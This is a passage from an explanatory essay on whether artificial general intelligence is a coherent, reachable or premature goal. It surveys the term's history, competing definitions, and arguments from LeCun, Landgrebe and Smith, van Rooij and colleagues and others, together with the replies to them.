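# Is artificial general intelligence hype or premature? The arguments and the replies

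## What AGI means and what its critics dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with general-purpose competence. Researchers dispute the exact definition, but they usually measure that competence against the range of things people can do or learn. AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which engineers build for one task or domain, such as filtering spam or playing chess, and have to rebuild or retrain for another. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has written AGI into its mission. For about twenty years, critics have argued that the goal makes no sense, is already covered by ordinary AI research, is premature, yields little when pursued, or is hype.

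### From thinking machines to special-purpose systems

Researchers pursued artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it had that name. The founders of artificial intelligence in the 1950s wanted "thinking machines" with a capacity comparable to that of the human mind, and a few projects pursued that goal directly. *What Is the Matter Here?* (2012), by Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel, names two that fell short: the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. Wang and Goertzel are computer scientists who helped to found AGI as a research field, so their history is a partisan one. The General Problem Solver looked for steps that would bring a problem closer to its goal. This method suits puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where the solver has to assign each letter a digit to make the sum correct. According to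 *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the first book on AGI, the program was too rigid to do much else.

The same chapter describes what became of Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in the mid-1980s to write down all common-sense knowledge in formal logic. This took so much labour that the project drifted away from general intelligence and instead produced a useful database and a highly specialised inference engine.

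Wang (2007) recounts in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that Wang still updates, that mainstream AI researchers moved to domain-specific problems and special-purpose solutions during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because they had come to see how hard the original problem was. Many of them regard this change as a sign that the field had matured. Wang and Goertzel quote the case for it from the field's standard textbook: researchers now build on existing theories, base their claims on theorems and experiments, and work on real applications instead of toy examples. Wang and Goertzel don't deny the practical achievements, but they object that more and more results in narrow domains had brought no clear progress toward a general-purpose system, and that nobody knew how to combine them. They add that most AGI researchers believe combining special-purpose systems will never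 produce a general one.

### How the name came about

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technologies, but hardly anyone noticed. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, quote his definition of AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

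In 2001 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin began collecting chapters for a book about general-purpose machines. The contributors tried the titles "Real AI" and "Synthetic Intelligence" but dropped both, according to the Chinese site Huxiu in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). Then Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and would later co-found the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" on the group's mailing list. Huxiu reports that the group chose the name in 2002. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001 and says that Legg did not know of Gubrud's work. Gubrud pointed out the earlier use in an online discussion around 2005.

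The people who adopted the name AGI thought they could build it soon. Peter Voss, a contributor to the book, wrote in August 2002 that current hardware and software were adequate for practical AGI systems, given the right design. His chapter, *Essentials of general intelligence*, is on the Kurzweil Library's site. When the book came out at the end of 2006, Goertzel and Pennachin used it to "christen" the field and said its work was explicitly aimed at engineering general intelligence "in the short term". Critics who called the work premature were therefore responding to a claim the founders had made.

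A first workshop had met on May 20 and 21 of that year, with around 40 researchers. Its organising institute announced that AI was "poised to make a transition" from specialised problem-solving systems to human-level and general intelligence, as KurzweilAI reported in *PowerPoints for first Artificial General Intelligence workshop available* (2006). The group was small and unfashionable. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Goertzel recalls that if you talked about building real thinking machines in the 1990s, "people thought you were a nutcase". An annual conference followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009. Wang writes that many in the group used "AGI" to mean simply the original "AI", and added a letter because others had taken the old label for problem-specific work.

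Legg has since said that nobody thought a detailed definition necessary at the time, because the term named a field of study, not an artefact. It was meant to distinguish the field from existing AI such as IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, as CXOToday reports in *DeepMind Defines Artificial General Intelligence*. A loose term is workable for a field of study, but it is harder to defend when a company welcomes the public to an "AGI era", as OpenAI's president did in September 2026, because people will ask what the threshold was and who set it.

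Musser reports a second shift in the meaning of "AGI", which many people now use to mean superhuman intelligence or even consciousness. This popular usage conflates generality with level of ability, which are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first language models were general even though they were barely articulate.

### How a large language model is trained

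The founders expected AGI to come from new designs for whole minds. Most of today's argument concerns the large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train in stages. They first split an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A training program then computes a penalty, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for one eighth. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting model can continue a text but is a poor assistant, so developers train it further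 on examples of instructions with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts, a scoring procedure rates them (by predicted human preference, or by an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests), and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In these later stages models learn to follow instructions, reason at length before answering and use tools. Developers normally freeze the parameters before release. A released model can use the text it is given, but it does not learn lastingly from experience unless someone trains it again or adds an outside memory.

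LLMs fit badly into the old division between narrow and general. In the first and longest stage of training, an LLM learns a single task, predicting text, which is as narrowly specified as chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that this task is special, because doing it well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and that people can ask the resulting model to do an open-ended range of things. He concludes that AGI arrived with the first such models. Wang objects that much of the public now treats "AGI" and "LLM" as synonyms and has never heard of other approaches to AGI.

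### The main definitions, and what each makes of a chess program

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and later chess engines play better than any human. Everyone in the AGI debate agrees that such a program is not AGI, but they give different reasons, which show what each definition of AGI measures.

In its 2018 charter OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This measures AI by paid work, so beating every human at chess would count for little, because chess employs very few people. A system must outperform people, not just match them, and do so without a person steering it. But "most" is not quantified, and it is unclear whether physical work such as plumbing and nursing counts. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include physical work, since it closed its robotics division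 in 2021. They also object that some tasks we associate with intelligence have no well-defined economic value, and that the definition seems to require deployment. A system might be able to do a job that law or custom keeps it from doing. The principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 give AGI less weight than the charter did, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

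Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a grid instead of a single scale, with generality (narrow or general) on one axis and performance levels on the other. Level 1 ("Emerging") is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. Level 2 ("Competent") is at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3 ("Expert") the 90th, and Level 4 (first "Virtuoso", now "Exceptional") the 99th. Level 5 ("Superhuman") is better than all humans. To earn a level in the general column, a system must reach it on most cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. Chess programs can therefore reach high levels without being general. In the version of the grid that the blog Zbigatron reproduces, Deep Blue is at Level 4 narrow and the modern engine Stockfish is at Level 5 narrow. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Level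 1 general, or "Emerging AGI".

In this scheme, the percentile for each task refers only to adults who have the relevant skill, so the system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate writers and its programming, presumably, with that of programmers. The label "Competent" AGI therefore understates the standard, because few if any people are as good as the median practitioner across most skilled tasks.

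François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, rejects adding up skills as a way to measure intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, so we can learn little about a system from its skill alone. Chollet's formal measure rises with the range of tasks a system can master and with how much those tasks differ from anything it was prepared for. It falls with the prior knowledge and experience the system needed to master them.

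Chollet uses chess as an example. When a person plays at a high level, we can infer intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a program, because it acquired its skill another way and that skill reflects the intelligence of its engineers. Chollet also uses this argument to answer the old complaint, known as the "AI effect", that whenever a computer masters something, critics say it was never real thinking. He thinks the critics have a point, because skill at a particular task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range. An advocate of the performance view can reply that someone who needs a contract drafted or a disease diagnosed does not care how the skill was acquired. Chollet accepts this when the task is fixed in advance and completing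 it is the only goal. The two sides disagree about situations that the designer did not foresee.

A fourth approach uses tests of human mental ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult, both in the breadth of its mental abilities and in how good it is at each. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of statistical work on mental tests. Ten abilities carry 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. A score of 100% signifies AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, though neither model is still current. GPT-5 had full marks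 for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories, so no further gain in mathematics could have raised its total. A chess engine would score close to nothing, since the tests include no chess and the engine can do little else.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure human-level AI, "not economy-level AI", and that their score does not directly predict automation. A system could therefore fall short of AGI in their sense while doing a great deal of paid work, or score 100% and still lack the trade knowledge that OpenAI's definition requires. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether it is enough for a system to perform when a person prompts it, whereas OpenAI's definition requires autonomy.

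Burnell and colleagues have since drawn up a similar profile of ten faculties, including attention, metacognition and social cognition. They would place a system on the distribution of human scores for each faculty. Their human sample is a representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, an easier standard than the well-educated adult or the skilled practitioner. They propose no single overall score, and they expect a system below the human median on even one faculty to struggle with at least some real-world tasks.

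### Wang's four readings of the "G"

All of these definitions use human abilities or human learning as the standard. Wang shows that this is only one option and distinguishes four meanings of "general".

On the first reading, an AGI can solve all problems. Wang calls this naive and says that critics have used it against the field although no AGI project ever proposed it; the 2006 workshop's volume claimed only a potential to solve any problem "given proper experience". On the second reading, which is the popular one, an AGI can solve every problem humans can solve. This makes LLMs look like the right path, but critics object that it is centred on humans and considers only behaviour. Others have meant a system that can solve all computable problems. Their example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideally rational agent, which is exact but uncomputable, so no computer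 can run it. On Wang's last reading, an AGI need only be able to *try* to solve any problem it can represent. Wang's reasoning system, NARS, fits this reading, as does the definition of intelligence in Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*: "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Critics have found this vague and unintuitive, since such a system might be general and still bad at most of what people do well.

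Deep Blue fails on all four readings. It cannot try a problem outside chess because it has no means of representing one. An LLM is harder to classify. It can attempt nearly anything a user can put into words, which partly satisfies the last reading, but Wang's definition also requires adaptation, and a model with frozen parameters adapts only within the text it is given.

### The objections

In their introduction to the 2006 workshop's volume, which appeared in 2007, Wang and Goertzel answered eight common doubts. Wang lists them as follows:

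1. AGI is impossible.
2. There is no such thing as general intelligence.
3. General-purpose systems are not as good as special-purpose ones.
4. AGI is already included in current AI.
5. It is too early to work on AGI.
6. AGI is nothing but hype.
7. AGI research is not fruitful.
8. AGI is dangerous.

The charge that AGI is dangerous is an objection to building it. It doesn't support the view that the idea is empty or premature, because anyone who fears AGI already accepts that it is a real possibility. The other seven charges reduce to six claims, because three of them together make one claim and another contains two.

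Some critics argue that AGI is impossible, that general intelligence does not exist, or that specialised systems are better. These objections all concern whether AGI is a coherent and reachable goal. Another objection is that AGI is already part of current AI. In 2007 that meant that AI research needed no separate AGI programme; people now also use it to mean that today's models already are AGI. The "too early" objection should be treated as two, because it can mean too early to build AGI or too early to prepare for it, for instance with laws or safety research. The remaining objections are that AGI research is unproductive and that AGI is hype, meaning that claims about it go beyond the evidence and persist because of the interests they serve.

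Critics often raise several of these objections together, and some combinations are inconsistent. AGI cannot be both impossible and already here. If it is already here, it cannot be too early to build it or prepare for it. Calling AGI premature also fits poorly with calling it impossible, since "too early" implies that a better time will come. And a critic who holds that the term has no definite meaning cannot consistently say that AGI is impossible or decades away, because those claims need a definite meaning as much as the advocates' claims do.

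Other pairs of claims are compatible. Someone can think it is too early to build AGI but already time to prepare for it. If preparation takes fifteen years and AGI is twenty years away, preparation must start within five years. The containment claim and the charge of unproductive research strengthen each other. If general-purpose systems came out of mainstream machine learning, then the separate programme that Goertzel, Wang and their colleagues set up was perhaps never needed. The hype claim is compatible with nearly everything, including the arrival of AGI, because sellers can exaggerate a real product, so proof that companies exaggerate would not show that AGI is far away.

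Some apparent contradictions about AGI are only differences of definition. One person can say that AGI has arrived and another that it is a long way off, and both can be right about the same machine. Morris and colleagues place several well-known definitions on their own scale. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's 2023 definition, under which that year's chatbots already qualified, is at Level 1. Legg's, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, is at Level 2, and OpenAI's is closest to Level 4.

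## Whether general intelligence is a coherent and reachable target

The definitions of AGI set different thresholds, but they all presuppose that some kind of intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, denies this. On a podcast in December 2025, when he was about to leave his research post at Meta, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect".

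### The case that humans are specialists

LeCun's favourite example is chess, which he thinks people play terribly. Playing well by calculation requires searching a branching tree of moves and replies, and the brain has too little memory for that. LeCun co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which argues that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest player ever, is superb only compared with other people. A program that a competent engineer can write without much trouble plays better than he does.

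They connect this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking, which we do without thinking, is hard for computers, while much of what we find hard is easy for them. They argue that evolution tuned us for survival in the physical world, and that we feel general only because we can't perceive our own blind spots. They accept that people adapt and specialise remarkably well, but only within the tasks that mattered to our ancestors.

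LeCun also uses a counting argument to claim that humans are ridiculously specialised. Suppose the eye sends the brain a million signals, each on or off. There are then 2^1,000,000 possible patterns. A rule for recognising something assigns yes or no to every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. (With three signals, there would be eight patterns and 256 rules.) The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these rules.

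The counting is correct, but it applies to every physical object. A machine that could represent any one of those rules would need a memory of 2^1,000,000 bits. That number has more than 300,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. If "general" means being able to compute all the rules, nothing could be general, and AGI researchers were never asking for that. Nearly all of the rules are also useless. They have no pattern, so each can only be written as a table with an entry for every possible input.

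Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning, but he argues that the architecture of a general system is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". He describes both the brain and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, a term for Alan Turing's mathematical description of a computer that can run any program. He also finds it amazing that people could invent chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

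Goldfeder and colleagues respond that people are not general in Hassabis's sense either. They think it is far from obvious that the brain is approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, its finite memory, time and attention allow it to handle very few of the possible problems.

Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, whereas LeCun's is impossible. A cheap laptop is also an approximate Turing machine. It can run any program that fits in its memory, but it can't find the right program for a task, which is the ability people want from AGI. The remark about inventing chess is better evidence. People learned calculus and aircraft design without a new brain, although evolution selected for neither. This is limited generality, as Chollet says of human intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues call "limited generality" a contradiction in terms, but ordinary English often uses "general"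 in a limited sense, as in "general hospital" for one that treats many kinds of illness but only in people.

Wang and Goertzel reply to the same objection by requiring only the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience". Taken literally, this still asks too much, since Turing proved in 1936 that there are problems no program can solve. In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (Mitchell and Xu, 2024), Bowen Xu, a doctoral student in AGI at Temple University, relays their more useful point that a system may need specialist knowledge for each specialist problem, while the machinery that acquires and manages the knowledge stays general. A system's generality then depends on whether it can learn to master a domain it has never met. In the same piece, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, takes a more cautious view. She writes that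 most cognitive scientists would describe intelligence as a complex mixture of general and specialised abilities, most of them adapted to a particular evolutionary niche.

Goldfeder and colleagues end up close to Wang and Goertzel. They want the field to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and could also do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. Such a system would be at least as hard to build as most versions of AGI, so their argument is about what to call the goal and which research to fund, not whether the goal can be reached. LeCun and Hassabis also disagree more about the concept than about current machines. In January 2026 both said that today's systems fell short of human-level intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic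 Forum in Davos.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem averages over

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem against AGI. David Wolpert proved it for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for optimisation in 1997. In the learning version, all learning algorithms do equally well on cases they have not seen when their results are averaged over all possible problems, with every problem counted equally.

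The example with three signals shows why. The signals can be on or off in eight combinations, and a learner has seen the correct answer for six of them. In all six, the answer was yes exactly when the first signal was on. Of the 256 possible rules, four fit these answers, one for each way of answering the remaining two combinations. If all four are equally likely, a learner that assumes the answer still follows the first signal will be right half the time on average, the same as one that assumes the opposite or guesses at random.

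Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no definition of AGI can feasibly cover everything computable. They also argue that a system that spreads a finite energy budget over infinitely many tasks has almost no energy for each, so a system that concentrates on a few will outperform it.

The theorem depends on counting all problems equally. A blog post by Pentera, a security company, explains that this puts most of the weight on functions with no structure, which are impossible to learn more or less by definition. Averaged the same way, physicists would predict no better than astrologers. Physics is still worth pursuing because the problems we meet are not a random draw from all possible problems.

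Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already built unequal weights into a definition of intelligence in 2007. They define it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they write it as a sum over all computable environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.

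With these weights, the learners in the example are no longer equal. "Yes when the first signal is on" is a shorter rule than the same rule with an exception added, so it gets more weight, and the learner that continues the pattern does better than the one that predicts a break from it. The theorem depends on a symmetry between problems, which the weighting breaks. Some agents are then better than others across the whole set of problems, so "general intelligence" has at least one exact meaning, under which it comes in degrees. Legg and Hutter called their version "universal" because they considered human intelligence "far too limited" as a standard.

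Goldfeder and colleagues still reject this definition as infeasible, since no finite system could be highly able in every computable environment. But an agent can score highly without that ability. The weights add up to a finite total, so a finite list of the simplest environments carries nearly all of the score, though that list may be extremely long. No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score, and Legg and Hutter acknowledged that they had practical problems to solve before the definition could become a test. Nor can anyone prove that the real world favours simple patterns, though people rely on that assumption as much as machines do.

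The theorem better supports a more modest objection on Wang's list, that general-purpose systems are worse than special-purpose ones. With fixed resources, a system built for one task can usually beat a system that also has to cover others. Goldfeder and colleagues draw a parallel with biology, where a generalist organism never has the ideal combination of traits for any one environment. But their energy argument assumes that each task needs its own energy, and a system that learns to read contracts has already learned much of what it needs to read court judgments. Specialised systems also need someone to build them, and on Chollet's account of chess programs, the general ability belongs to the engineers.

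### Landgrebe and Smith's argument that AGI is impossible

A goal can be coherent and still be impossible to reach. Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith have argued since their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that no machine will ever achieve AGI. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the case and answer their critics. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

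1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely the human organism in its natural and social environment.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. Therefore no computer program can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence generates.

They use "complex system" to mean a system that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context, and has no stable set of possible states for an equation to range over. They are strict materialists, and they think the obstacle is that we will never obtain the necessary models, not that computers are too slow.

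The formal core of the argument is a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic when the average over time along a single path equals the average across all possible paths. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how the two averages can differ. In each round, a coin toss multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a single gambler who wins as often as she loses multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, or by √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%.

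Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen to $110.25, although three of the four gamblers have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000 because a very small share of gamblers have enormous fortunes, while a gambler with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents.

Developers estimate a machine learning model's errors in use by measuring its errors on a sample of data. This estimate is reliable only if the sample and the later cases come from the same fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic, so the future keeps departing from any sample of the past. They conclude that good results in training do not guarantee good results in use.

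That is right about the guarantee, but a system can work without one. The gamble is non-ergodic, yet a schoolchild can model it exactly. A short program can also work out how to play it well. Someone who stakes a quarter of her wealth in each round will typically grow richer by about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems. But then non-ergodicity can't be what makes a process impossible to model, and the second premise has to rest on their broader claims about complexity.

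The larger problem is that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. If nobody will ever have an adequate model of the brain, then nobody will reproduce a brain from such a model. But this does not rule out a machine that can do what people do, because a program that performs a task needs a model of the task, not of the person who does it. Deep Blue's engineers, for example, modelled chess rather than Kasparov. Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe LLMs as perfectly computable partial models of a complex system, so they need to explain why better and broader partial models could never add up to general competence.

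Their reason is that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, as we see when illness or drugs disturb part of the brain. This shows that a brain needs its parts, but it doesn't show that everything with a brain's abilities needs the same parts, any more than a bird with a broken wing shows that aircraft must flap.

Their own account of intelligence adds to the difficulty. They write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. Yet on their view, no adequate mathematical model of the brain's surroundings exists. The brain is therefore a physical system that copes with an open world without modelling it completely, and they have to explain why a trained machine could not do the same. Their one suggestion is that much practical skill operates below consciousness and could never be turned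 into training data. That may be a serious obstacle for systems that learn mainly from text, but it is a claim about what data people can collect, which mathematics can't settle.

Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they respond to two popular arguments that AGI must be possible. One appeals to the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough neural network can match any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as we like. They point out that the theorem applies only to fixed functions, and that it proves a suitable network exists but not that training will find it. The other appeals to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, and so presumably a brain. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that nobody could measure the starting state of a brain's roughly 10^26 interacting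 particles.

They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But people can't predict an open environment either, and a machine that reproduced one competent person's path through life would be AGI by most definitions. That leaves their claim that we can't get the models, which is much weaker than their thesis that no machine will *ever* achieve AGI.

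Landgrebe and Smith list faults in well-known benchmarks but acknowledge that these don't prove AGI impossible. They predict that machines will fail on tests with fresh, held-out material because machines can't cope with token sequences absent from their training data. Read literally, this claim about new sequences is already false, since chatbots handle the paragraphs people type into them, and most of those are new. Landgrebe and Smith must mean a deeper sort of novelty, and until they specify it the prediction is hard to test.

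### Whether human-like behaviour is too hard to learn

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept much of what Landgrebe and Smith deny. They grant that cognition is a form of computation and that a program for human-like behaviour exists. They argue that nobody can find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time, and they offer a theorem to prove it.

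They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many error-free, unbiased examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A string of at most *n* bits describes each situation, and her program must fit within a fixed amount of memory. The standard for success is very low. If ten behaviours are possible and two of them are human-like in a given situation, a random choice is right 20% of the time. Her program only has to beat that rate by some small margin, and her method only has to produce such a program some of the time. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1/*n*^*d* for some fixed number *d*.

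van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and prove that it is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. For an intractable problem the cost soon becomes astronomical. The proof works by contradiction, using a second problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone hands you a source of questions with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true: either a small, efficient program predicts every answer, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin. You have to say which. This sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

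Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. You could give it the questions and answers as if they were situations and behaviours, run it several times, and test the best resulting program on fresh questions. If that program did better than chance, you could conclude that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. You would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so there can be no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

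Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They describe today's systems as "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece would not help, because putting the pieces together would then be intractable.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds that the proof uses the wrong kind of data. Dr. Ingenia's task is to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives her method the questions and answers of Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from almost any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Human behaviour is highly structured (a record of people's chess moves, for instance, has to reflect the rules of chess), so a method might work on it and fail on other sources.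 The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn *every* such source, which theorists have known in some form since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

Guerzhoy illustrates the error by replacing "human-like behaviour" in the proof with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. Every step works as well as before, so the proof would rule out learning to classify those images, which a neural network did in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

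One possible defence of the theorem starts from a common assumption, mentioned by van Rooij and colleagues, that people with pen and paper can, in principle, compute any computable function. If so, records of human behaviour might include the output of procedures that no learner can work out from examples, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography. Guerzhoy replies that people have small working memories and write down their intermediate steps, which may make learning much easier if the data include them. Removing those steps would make the task artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key. He also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, rather than just known ones and their close relatives.

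Any repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. The 2012 network succeeded partly because its design suited natural images. Children acquire human behaviour within a few years, so at least one kind of learner has biases that suit this problem. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce those biases, and van Rooij and colleagues could fairly ask how an engineer would find a substitute, but the theorem doesn't establish how difficult that would be.

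Even a sound proof would apply only to machines that behave like people. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at work, and such a system could draft contracts in a way that no human lawyer would. Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger argument against the claim that AGI is inevitable, since anyone who says a search is bound to succeed ought to have a method that provably succeeds. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and he does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is tractable to learn.

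## Whether AGI needs research of its own, and whether that research has paid off

Even if AGI is a coherent goal that nobody has proved impossible, researchers may not need to aim at it. Ordinary AI research already covers vision, language, planning and learning. According to the older form of the containment claim, researchers who solve these parts will end up with general intelligence as well, so a separate AGI programme would add nothing. People have pursued AGI under one name or another since the 1950s, and critics also object that they have nothing to show for it.

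### The case for specialised systems

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford defended specialised AI. They objected to making the field's goal the Turing Test, which a program passes if a judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. They thought this goal led researchers to disown successes such as expert systems, which apply specialist knowledge to a narrow problem. People called these systems "brittle" because they worked only in their intended domain, but Hayes and Ford argued that nobody makes that complaint about other machines. Others dismissed such programs as "idiot savants". Hayes and Ford replied that they looked forward to owning several, for jobs like mowing the lawn and preparing taxes.

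They compared AI with flight. For centuries, inventors tried to copy birds, with feathers and flapping wings. Progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and worked on separate problems. The Wright brothers dealt with power-to-weight ratio, lift, stability and steering one at a time, and their aircraft did not fly like a bird.

This is a good argument for breaking a problem up, but the Wrights chose those problems because they wanted an aircraft, and they had to make all the solutions work together in one machine. Research groups that choose their problems independently don't have to make their solutions work together.

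Hayes and Ford write that a collection of specialised techniques would never pass the Turing Test, because it would be superhuman in some ways and "curiously inept in others", and they think that nobody should mind. They argue against wanting a human-like whole, which doesn't support the idea that ordinary research will produce one anyway.

Specialisation also makes progress easier to measure. A team working on translation can try each new program on the same sentences and count the errors. Hayes and Ford point out that the Turing Test detects only complete success. A program that gave itself away in a tenth of its answers would usually fail, as would a far worse one. AGI researchers also have difficulty measuring partial progress. In a 2014 survey of the field, Goertzel concluded that finished human-level AGI might be fairly easy to recognise, for example in a robot that graduates from university,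 but that measures of progress towards it were still controversial.

### Whether the parts add up

Good studies of the parts can fail to accumulate. Newell (1973), co-author of the General Problem Solver, made this complaint about experimental psychology in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*. He had to comment on a set of symposium papers that he admired individually but could not fit together. Psychologists would discover a phenomenon and then ask an either-or question about it, such as whether people have one memory store or two. In a few minutes he listed 59 phenomena, and he added 24 of these questions. He thought psychologists never really settled any of them.

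One of Newell's examples was an experiment in which people hear three items in the left ear while hearing three others in the right. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then the other than to report the items in pairs. Psychologists first explained this by the time it takes to switch between ears. After hundreds of papers, a new article proposed that the order of reporting matters only because it changes how long each item has to stay in memory. Newell was confident that this would not settle the matter either.

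He thought the problem was that people can do the same task by different methods, and a small experiment does not show which one they used. Psychologists were identifying some of the mind's operations but not its control structure, the part of a program that determines which operation comes next. Among other remedies, he proposed building a single program that could follow the instructions for every experiment. A theorist who added a mechanism to explain one result would then have to make sure the program still reproduced the others.

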